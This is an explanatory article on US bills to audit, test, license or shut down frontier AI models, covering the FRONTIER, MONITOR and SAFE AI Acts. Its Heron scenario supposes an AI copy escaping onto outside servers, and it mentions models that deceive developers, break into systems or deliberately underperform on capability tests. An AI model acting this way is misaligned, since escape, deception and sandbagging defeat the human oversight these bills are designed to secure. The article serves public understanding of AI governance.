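# Proposals in Congress to monitor or slow advanced AI development

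## How Congress came to weigh limits on AI development

Since 2025, members of the United States Congress have introduced bills that would put the developers of the most capable AI systems under federal supervision. The milder bills would make companies publish safety plans or open their work to auditors. Stronger ones would have a government agency test new models, and some would let the agency keep those models off the market. At least one would outlaw a class of systems. By early December 2026, no such bill had become law.

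The bills concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The companies that train them are called frontier developers. In the United States, these are mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Some bills add a revenue test so that only the largest companies carry the full duties. Much of the disagreement is about when the rules should apply, because a model passes through several stages before the public sees it, and a rule that applies at one stage may not cover what happens at the others.

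### How a frontier model is made

A developer begins work on a model by cleaning and filtering data, much of it text from the internet. The next stage is pretraining, which uses a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network predicts the next fragment of a text, called a token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct token slightly more likely. After trillions of tokens, the network has gained broad knowledge and skills.

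Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in pretraining. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A network with one trillion parameters that learns from 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10^26 FLOP. That figure recurs in legislation as a compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Such a run takes about a month on 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which few organizations can afford. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) singles out pretraining as especially sensitive to policies on access to computing power because it requires so much hardware.

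The network is not yet a usable product, so in post-training the developer trains it further on examples of good answers and on feedback about its own attempts, until it behaves like an assistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model it announced in June 2026 gives a fair idea of the later stages. The company saved snapshots of the model during training and ran most of its published tests on the final ones, checking among other things how much the model could help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. Employees tried the model in their own work, and the company drew on reports from this pilot when assessing the model's behavior. Outside testers also examined it, including the nonprofit evaluator METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

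Anthropic then released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with filters that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, the same network with the relevant filters lifted, went only to a small number of vetted partners. Because one model can be released twice under different conditions, a law that takes effect at release has to specify which kind counts.

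Outsiders see least of the stage before release, when companies use their AI systems internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only inside the organization that developed it. Companies often use internal versions that comply with any request, and they may let a model change their code or launch training runs, which a customer's chatbot can't do. If this goes far enough, it becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with little human involvement. Internal use generates no customers, reviews or complaints, so a regulator who waits for release learns nothing about it. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site, and with drugs, whose makers must submit trial protocols before testing begins.

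In practice developers move back and forth between the stages, but they give lawmakers roughly these openings:

| Stage | What the developer does | Where a law could step in |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Gathers data and chips | Notice of large training runs; a pause |
| Training | Pretrains and post-trains the network | Monitoring of computing power |
| Testing | Measures abilities and safeguards | Government tests; outside audits |
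| Internal use | Puts the model to work on its own projects | Reports on internal use; inspections |
| Release | Opens the model to partners or the public | Pre-release approval |
| After release | Monitors and updates the model | Incident reports; emergency orders |

In this debate, a pause is a temporary legal halt to developing AI systems above a stated level until a stated condition is met. The outside auditor in several proposals is an independent verification organization, a private body that the government licenses or recognizes to check a developer's safety work. Under pre-release approval, or licensing, a developer may not release a model until the government permits it. An emergency order is a government order to stop, restrict or shut down a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already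 tests AI models and writes standards for them.

### What a bill has to get through

A member of Congress may first circulate a discussion draft, which is bill text for comment. Once the member introduces the bill, it goes to the committee that handles its subject, and most bills get no further. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* describes the committee's chair as the main gatekeeper. The chair picks the few bills that will get a hearing, where witnesses testify, or a markup, where committee members vote on amendments and then on sending the bill to the full chamber.

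In the House, the majority party's leaders decide which bills reach the floor. Most of those bills go through a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and requires a two-thirds vote to pass. For the rest, the Rules Committee proposes terms tailored to each bill, and a simple majority is enough.

Passing a bill is harder in the Senate. The Senate can take up a bill at once only if every senator consents. Without that consent, a simple majority cannot end debate on a bill, so a minority can block it by prolonging debate, a tactic known as the filibuster. Supporters then need cloture, which requires 16 senators to sign a motion and, two session days later, three-fifths of the Senate, normally 60 senators, to vote for it.

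The Senate's 60-vote hurdle still stood in early December 2026. Democrats will hold 56 seats from January, as Greene (2026) reported in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*, so they will need at least four Republicans to pass most bills. A simple majority could weaken the filibuster by setting a new precedent. But according to Mesa (2026), in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*, Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to abolish the filibuster, lost the December 1 contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not committed either way. A smaller change could matter more for AI. Several AI safety bills have sponsors from both parties, and Senators Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Republican, have proposed letting bipartisan bills pass with a simple majority, although adopting that proposal would itself take 67 votes.

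Budget reconciliation, a procedure for spending and tax bills, needs only 51 votes in the Senate, but strict limits on what those bills can contain make it poorly suited to safety rules.

Both chambers must pass the same text. The president then has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto it, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. President Donald Trump, who opposes new restrictions on AI companies, keeps the veto power until January 2029. An override in the Senate would take 67 votes if everyone voted, 11 more than the Democrats will have, so abolishing the filibuster would not by itself be enough to enact an AI bill over his veto. The Congressional Research Service notes that overrides are rare and that Congress typically has to accommodate the president's position earlier in the process.

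The current Congress, the 119th, ends on January 3, 2027, according to Ballotpedia's *119th United States Congress*. A bill that has not become law by then expires, as the Library of Congress' *Tip of the Congressional Iceberg Redux* (2020) explains, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it and start over in committee. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar got an AI accountability bill out of committee in the previous Congress, but it expired without becoming law, and in 2026 they were negotiating a successor.

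### From the 2023 hearings to the 2026 midterms

Congress first seriously considered limits on AI development in 2023, at the industry's prompting. In May of that year Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Bloomberg Government's *AI Threats Confront Eager Congress Grappling With Learning Curve* (2023) called such pleas from AI companies for safeguards an "unusual request". In July the subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and two professors, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. According to a report carried by WUWM (2023), a public radio station, lawmakers at that hearing seemed to agree on the need for a new agency with enforcement powers. Kevin McCarthy, the Republican Speaker of the House, was already pushing back on the idea.

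In September 2023 the subcommittee's chair, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a framework for legislation. The framework, an outline without legal text, proposed an independent oversight body that would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models.

Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, preferred to start with education and hosted nine closed-door forums with industry leaders and experts. When Turner Lee reviewed the forums in *How Congress can secure Biden's AI legacy*, Congress had still passed no AI legislation, although the European Union had agreed on its AI Act and American states were rushing to pass their own laws. Late in 2024, congressional leaders considered a year-end package of research funding and guidelines, as Bloomberg Law's *Year-End AI Bill Gains Momentum as Challenges in Congress Loom* (2024) reported,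 but Congress did not pass it.

Republicans took control of the White House and both chambers in January 2025, and the new Congress's first big fight over AI was about restraining regulators. Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into that year's budget bill. This was an attempt at preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) laid out the case for the moratorium, arguing that a patchwork of state rules would burden American firms and help China compete. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, but preemption has been part of the bargaining ever since.

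Hawley and Blumenthal revived the idea of federal limits on September 29, 2025, when they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems. California enacted its own frontier AI law the same day, and New York followed in December. Kwon and Casper found that enforcement of the federal bill would begin only when a company releases a system externally, which leaves a gap before release, when outsiders see least.

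Members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI by mid-September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The broadest bipartisan safety measure, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, combines published safety frameworks with a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, also from opposite parties, proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order dangerous models shut down.

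A series of warnings from inside the industry made a slow debate urgent in September 2026, while companies were disclosing that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) traces the sequence. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly and accused both Anthropic and his former employer, OpenAI, of racing toward self-improving superintelligence. Superintelligence means AI that exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, though the bills define it differently. Amodei then published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed the same day.

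Members of Congress reacted within days. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Thune, Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, were working on a bipartisan safety bill, in large part because of Coxon's resignation. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, had a "kill switch" bill ready. A group of House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the pre-election recess until safeguards passed. "We cannot disagree about the imperative for Congress to act," they wrote in a letter quoted in CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

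Politicians disagreed about whether a law was needed. Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves, and Trump called the alarm a "hoax". Those who wanted a law did not agree on which one. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that neither party was united behind a plan. Some safety advocates and some Democrats disliked the Obernolte-Trahan bill because of preemption. Thune was unsure whether his own bill would get "any traction", and several senators said that their Republican colleagues had not discussed AI regulation in depth at that week's policy lunch. By September 16 the window for action before the elections was "essentially shut", according to Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026). Republican senators then blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills, and on September 29 the White House and the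 leading companies signed a voluntary accord instead.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 3 elections and will run the committees and the floor from January 2027, but the president can still veto bills.

### The four positions

Supporters and opponents of the proposals hold four basic positions, and some people hold more than one. Trahan, for example, has said that her own bill should "just be the start".

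- Audits and reporting: frontier developers should disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and let outsiders check their safety work, while the decision to train or release a model stays with them.
- Government testing or approval: a federal agency should examine frontier models itself and, in the stronger versions, be able to withhold permission for a release or order a shutdown.
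- A pause or ban: Congress should halt development above a stated level until someone can show that it is safe to go on, or prohibit superintelligence outright.
- No new federal controls: existing law and the companies' own restraint are enough, and a legal brake on American developers would cost the country its lead over China.

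## Bills requiring outside audits and incident reports

In the House, Obernolte and Trahan have proposed audits and reporting, the mildest of the four positions. They released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026 and introduced its core provisions in July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.

Both texts build on state law. California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules on safety plans and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The federal versions would displace parts of those laws.

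### The June draft and the July bill

The draft ran to 269 pages, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), and much of it dealt with other matters, such as job losses and research funding. Its safety rules applied to a company that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations only if the company's revenue also exceeded $50 million, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. A well-funded laboratory with nothing yet to sell could therefore have trained frontier models without any duties under the draft.

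The draft placed heavier duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, these companies would have to publish a safety plan and hire an independent verification organization licensed by CAISI. The organization would check whether the company had followed its plan and whether the plan was good enough. The first review would be due within a year of enactment, and later ones every six months.

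Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the draft in response to comments. The July bill has three tiers, and the upper two depend on spending as well as revenue, both counted over the previous 36 months.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Basic duties (release reports, incident reports) | Over 10^26 operations and $50 million in revenue | Over 10^26 operations |
| Published safety plan | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending |
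| Licensed verification organization | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours to law enforcement if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation per day | The same, but $10 million for defying an emergency order |
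| Emergency orders | None | Issued by the Secretary of Commerce |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None |

The July bill places duties on more developers than the June draft did, but fewer face the strictest check. Under the June draft, a company with $1 billion in revenue and $5 billion in AI spending would have needed a check by a licensed organization. Under the July bill, it needs only a yearly audit by a firm without a license. The strictest tier probably contains about five companies.

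LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that on July 23 the House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. Trahan proposed further revisions on November 19. The rest of this account of the bill follows the July text.

### Who audits, and against what standard

The House text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires large and very large developers to have a compliance audit every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its own safety plan. The auditor must have expertise in frontier models but doesn't need a license, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses the auditor and may pay for the work, but the payment can't depend on the result.

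Very large developers must also hire a licensed verification organization to judge whether the plan and the company's practices are adequate. To get a license, an organization submits its proposed tests and methods, explains how it will keep them current, and shows that it is independent of the AI industry. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security grants or denies the license and can later revoke it.

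Each developer chooses its own licensed organization. The bill's ban on payment that depends on results appears only in its rules for the compliance audit. For licensed organizations, the bill leaves conflicts of interest and funding disclosure to regulations that the Under Secretary would write.

The organizations would all apply one test. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and the size of each. Read as a comparison of expected values, that means:

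expected benefits > probability of a catastrophe × loss if it happens

Suppose a model is expected to bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $5 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $50 billion, so the model passes the bill's test. At 3 percent, the expected loss is $150 billion, and it fails. The bill contains no method for estimating such probabilities or assigning a dollar value to lives, so two competent organizations could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The test also sets no upper limit on risk, so a sufficiently useful model could pass with a risk that many people would refuse to accept.

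### One model, from safety plan to emergency order

A hypothetical company with $12 billion in revenue and $20 billion in AI spending over the past three years is training a model called Heron.

The company has already published its safety plan on its website. In the plan, the company set its own danger levels at which it would act, subject to minimum requirements from the Under Secretary. The plan also describes how the company tests for those levels, guards the model's parameters against theft, and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The company now has to follow the plan or face fines. It has also registered with the government and named its main owners.

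The company first uses Heron to write code internally. The FRONTIER Act covers this use, unlike the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which Kwon and Casper criticized for taking effect only at external release. At least every three months, the company must submit a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, unless it agrees on another schedule with the Under Secretary.

The verification organization has access to the company's staff, systems and unredacted records, and it must report at least every six months. It finds that the company's monitoring misses many of Heron's actions. The company and the Under Secretary receive the report at the same time, and a series of deadlines begins:

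- By day 14, the company tells the organization what it has done or will do about the problem.
- Within seven more days, the organization gives its opinion on whether that is adequate.
- By day 30, the company sends the Under Secretary its response and the organization's opinion, and publishes a summary with a redacted copy of the report.

If the organization considers the response inadequate, the company can still release Heron unless the Under Secretary's regulations have made the correction mandatory. The company needs no permit and only has to publish a report, no later than the release, on Heron's intended uses, its restrictions and the results of its risk assessments.

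Two months later, a copy of Heron working inside the company bypasses its restrictions and starts running on outside servers. The bill lists "loss of control" as a critical safety incident, along with unauthorized access to a model's parameters, actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and deception by a model that undermines its developer's controls and materially increases the danger. The company must report the incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has lost control of Heron. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so a company might argue that a brief escape from a test environment doesn't qualify.

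The verification organization now decides that its earlier findings no longer hold, so it has seven days to file a supplemental report. If it concludes that Heron poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must also refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons, committing a cyberattack or a violent or property crime without human supervision, or escaping human control.

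The Secretary may then issue a provisional order, after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem if there is time. The order could stop short of shutting Heron down, for example by keeping the model off any internet-connected machine until the company installs better monitoring. If a corrective step would remove the danger, the order has to describe it.

The company has 10 days to request a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order. A decision is due within 30 days of the request. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, so if the company files on the last day and the decision takes the full 30 days, the Secretary could have only five days to issue a final order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a new finding. The Secretary must lift the order once the company has met its conditions. Anyone who willfully defies an order faces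 up to 10 years in prison.

### The supporters' case

Supporters want the government to see what AI companies are doing before it decides how much more to do. The companies now hold much of the relevant evidence, particularly about how they use their own models internally. Incident reports and audits would reveal some of it without requiring Congress to settle first how dangerous the models are. The country will have lost little if the danger proves small, and if it proves large, officials will have a record of incidents, experienced auditors and a way to stop a particular model.

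In the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, one of the sponsors cited a model's escape from its test environment that same week. The FRONTIER Act would probably have required the model's developer to report the escape within three days.

The sponsors also argue that private auditors can keep up with the technology better than a federal agency can. *Frequently Asked Questions*, published by Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office about the June draft, describes verification organizations as more agile than a regulator and able to use the same technologies as the companies they check. Private auditors also cost the public little, since the developers hire them.

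The cost to developers also looks modest. If a verification organization charged $10 million a year, an illustrative figure, three years would cost 0.3 percent of the smallest AI budget in the top tier. Beyond the fee, companies would spend staff time and expose sensitive information. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry complaints about the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime". Small developers have less reason to worry about the July version, which focuses on the largest developers and most advanced models, according to Obernolte's statement in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

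Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill. Support from both parties matters because the bill would need the votes of 60 senators and a Republican president's signature. Obernolte and Trahan wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the rules must be able to survive changes of Congress and administration, and that only a policy written by both parties would last.

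The revisions persuaded at least one opponent. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, opposed the June draft but endorsed the July bill, according to an announcement on Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional press releases. OpenAI also supports the bill, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Support from a company that the bill would regulate makes passage easier, though it may also suggest that the company expects little difficulty complying.

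### Checking companies against their own promises

Some safety advocates think the approach requires too little. One group said so as soon as the June draft appeared, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The underlying problem is that, without binding safety rules, an AI auditor mostly compares a company's conduct with the company's own promises, which are easy to keep if it promises little. A financial auditor, by contrast, compares a company's accounts with accounting rules that the company didn't write.

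One objection to the yearly compliance audit is that the developer writes the plan and can change it if a commitment becomes inconvenient, provided it publishes a justification within 30 days. For a developer with $3 billion in AI spending, the compliance audit is the only outside audit the bill requires. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements could make weak plans illegal, but the House text lists only the topics they must address, not how strict they must be. For instance, it doesn't specify how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

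Supporters answer that verification organizations would judge whether a company's plan is adequate, as well as whether the company follows it. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, points out that the bill sets one public standard for companies and verifiers. The bill leaves the testing methods open so that competing verifiers can improve them. On this view, a detailed technical standard written into law today would soon be out of date, and the government could still revoke the license of a verifier that did poor work.

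An organization that hopes to keep its client has a reason to be lenient, but for the top tier the bill also gives it a reason to be strict, at least on paper. It can lose its license if a model it has verified lacks adequate safeguards, unless it shows that it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. The Under Secretary can order extra assessments to reproduce earlier findings, so a license can be revoked before a disaster happens. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill shields licensed organizations from nearly all liability for catastrophes.

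The reply assumes, though, that good methods will be available and that an official will be able to tell them from bad ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a similar plan from OpenAI, warned that third-party audits and severe-risk evaluations depend on methods that do not yet exist. The June draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI and allowed it to pay technical experts above the usual federal scale. The July bill drops both provisions, as *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* observes. An Under Secretary without enough staff would have to rely heavily on applicants' claims about their own tests.

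Even a highly critical assessment doesn't automatically force a company to change anything. The bill sets fines for failing to hire an organization, give it access, respond to its findings or publish them, but none specifically for rejecting its advice. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, and strict rules could close much of this gap. Members of Congress would have to vote on the bill without knowing what those rules will contain.

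Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, welcomed the bill but argued that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. The bill requires companies to keep audit reports and supporting material for at least five years, but not to log safety decisions as they make them. An auditor may therefore have to reconstruct a decision months later from whatever records the company kept.

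The audits would also start slowly. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers then have a year from the first usable license to hire a licensed organization. Even if that license were issued the same day as the rules, a developer could wait about 18 months after enactment to hire one. The first report might take another six months, and frontier developers release several models in those two years.

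Employees could fill some of the gaps, since they often learn of a problem before any auditor does. The July bill lets any member of the public, including an employee, confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary, so Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* is slightly too harsh in faulting the bill for giving whistleblowers no avenue to report violations. But the bill does nothing for an employee whose company fires them for reporting, whereas the June draft would have entitled that person to reinstatement and double back pay.

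## Bills requiring government testing or approval

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could often release a model over its auditor's objections. Several other proposals would have officials test frontier models themselves or decide whether a company may release them. Supporters of these proposals think that a company under pressure to ship a product shouldn't make the final judgment about how dangerous it is.

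Officials already exercise some power over model releases without a law written for the purpose. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the two forms of Anthropic's new model. Six days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked the department for its legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). OpenAI also held back the general launch of GPT-5.6 that summer at the government's request. It first gave the model to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. On July 8, Axios reported that the Trump administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, sees this as government approval in practice.

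Executive Order 14409 provides for a voluntary review of models before release, but it left many details open. On August 4, five Democratic senators, including Adam Schiff of California, wrote to the administration about what the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) called unpredictable oversight and opaque standards. They argued that a rigorous and predictable process needs a statute (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). Such a law would restrain officials as well as companies, because it would specify what officials may demand and on what grounds.

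### The main proposals

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. A year later, Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz were negotiating a Senate bill, but they have not published a text. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, outlined the SAFE AI Act on November 19, 2026, and released a discussion draft on December 2, Targeted News Service reported. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Because the current Congress ends a month later, he will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

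| Proposal | Who tests the model | Before what stage | What the developer needs | Who can stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Release | To take part in the testing program | Nobody, if the developer takes part |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Release | Government approval | The government, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Internal use and release | A model that meets federal safety standards | The Secretary of Commerce |
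| Thune-Klobuchar-Cruz draft | Still in dispute in September 2026 | Release | A design that aims to prevent catastrophic risks | The government, subject to a challenge in federal court |

Two further bills, both nicknamed "kill switch" bills, concern the power to shut down a dangerous model.

Even if a bill doesn't mention appeals, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally lets a company ask a federal court to set aside a final agency decision that is arbitrary or unlawful, unless Congress provides otherwise. But a lawsuit can easily last longer than a model remains among the most advanced, so a quick hearing, such as the 30-day one in the FRONTIER Act, might help a developer more than the right to sue.

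### Tests without a passing grade

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program. Anyone developing a system trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and hand over whatever the department requested, including code, training data and the model's parameters. A developer that refused could not release the system and would face daily fines.

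The program would offer classified tests. Red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses, would need skills comparable to those of sophisticated malicious actors. Where feasible, outside experts would make their own classified assessments. The developer would then receive a formal report on the risks.

The bill has no provision for what happens if that report is alarming. It sets no passing grade and gives the Secretary of Energy no power to block a release, so it also has no appeal procedure. A developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had done badly on every test.

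Hawley and Blumenthal say the bill is meant to collect evidence before Congress decides how to regulate. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, covering areas such as certification and licensing, and then update the recommendation every year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, MIRI, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, praises the bill for taking the danger seriously and notes that the department would have to study even nationalization, a government takeover of the technology, as an option.

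Kwon and Casper's complaint about the gap before release applies to the ban, because the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. But the duty to take part already covers a developer that takes steps to start a training run for a commercial system, and the fines apply to that duty too. The department could therefore arguably demand the parameters of a model that a company was using only internally. The company could keep using the model during testing, however, so much of the gap would remain.

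The bill's definitions suit a research program better than a permit system. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case where a system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", which every current chatbot sometimes does. The list of incidents to test for also includes significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. Researchers can usefully gather data on all of this, but an official who had to reject any model with such faults would probably never approve one.

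Read literally, the bill could also block new releases for up to 90 days after enactment, because the ban on release isn't tied to when the program opens, and a developer can't take part in a program that doesn't exist yet. A court might well reject that reading.

### Approval before release

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, under which an advanced model would need approval before release. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill leaves out this approval decision. Under the MONITOR Act, independent verification organizations would test models, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the evaluations.

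Support for licensing had declined since 2023, when OpenAI advocated it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a federal government that had grown wary of overregulation and an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. But by the summer of 2026 the administration was reviewing models informally, and Hashim and colleagues see the MONITOR Act as a way to formalize that practice.

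Schiff (2026) had set out his reasons in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. He argued that Congress had let social media companies regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake. He liked the idea of truly independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted a law requiring them at every company.

Dividing the work between private testers and a public regulator means that the government needs fewer technical staff, but officials have to approve or reject a model based largely on someone else's report. If the developer chooses and pays the testers, their reasons to be lenient matter more than they do under the FRONTIER Act, because a favorable report would help the company get a permit. The regulator could guard against this by repeating some of the tests, but that would require more technical staff.

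The Thune-Klobuchar-Cruz draft would also let the government block unsafe models. It would place a broader duty of care, a legal obligation to guard against foreseeable harm, on developers of the most advanced models, who would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. These details come from Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, which summarizes a Reuters account based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks.

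A duty of care can cover dangers the bill doesn't list, but it gives a company less certainty than a fixed test because the company has to guess how much precaution an official or a judge will later consider enough. If the government blocked a release, the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

The senators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz said the talks concerned catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats. A bill limited to those threats would not cover a model breaking into computer networks, the kind of incident that had alarmed Congress that summer.

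In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. On December 4, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier AI bills under consideration, not including this one.

### The SAFE AI Act

The draft bill from Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them, either internally or to the public. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues compare the draft with MONITOR and a revised FRONTIER Act and call it the strongest of the three.

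Under this requirement, government evaluators would test Heron, the hypothetical model whose copy escaped onto outside servers, before the company's engineers could use it to write code. They might miss the holes in the company's monitoring, but they would have looked for them before Heron had access to the company's systems.

Developers constantly produce new internal versions of their models. If each one needed a full evaluation, researchers could spend much of their time waiting. A workable rule would probably exempt small changes, which would give companies a reason to describe large changes as small ones.

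#### Liability

The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Suppose the escaped copy of Heron deletes a hospital's records. Under ordinary negligence law, the hospital would have to prove that the developer was careless, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. Making the developer liable for the model's action could spare the hospital much of that work. It would also give the developer a financial reason to prevent accidents that no federal standard anticipated.

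The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on OpenAI's own policy proposals, said that liability for severe harms would attach consequences to a developer's other obligations, but warned that turning the principle into a workable standard is hard. A court would have to decide, for example, whether an action was unintended if a user's instructions were vague. And no company can pay for a disaster that costs more than everything it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does less to prevent a pandemic than to prevent smaller harms, such as harm to a single hospital.

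#### Limits on speed

The draft's most unusual provisions concern how fast AI improves. CAISI could require a company to specify and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or to accept similar bounds on what goes into developing its models. The two kinds of limit would work differently. Suppose a company may no more than triple its training compute each year. If better algorithms also halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, its models will improve as if compute had grown sixfold:

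3 (more compute) × 2 (better algorithms) = 6

The limit on compute would therefore restrain only part of the progress. A limit on capabilities would cover both parts, but CAISI would need a scale for measuring capabilities. Scores on any one benchmark stop being informative once models solve nearly all of it, so CAISI would have to keep replacing its tests and find a way to compare results across them. It would also have to catch any company that deliberately did poorly on a test to stay within its limit.

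CAISI could also make companies maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues read the two provisions together as allowing CAISI to ban fully automated AI research, which is the extreme case of recursive self-improvement. Much would depend on what counts as "meaningful". An employee who has to approve 1,000 changes by AI systems in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each, which makes the oversight mostly nominal. A rule could set a minimum review time or limit the number of changes per reviewer, but either would slow the research, which some supporters would consider a benefit.

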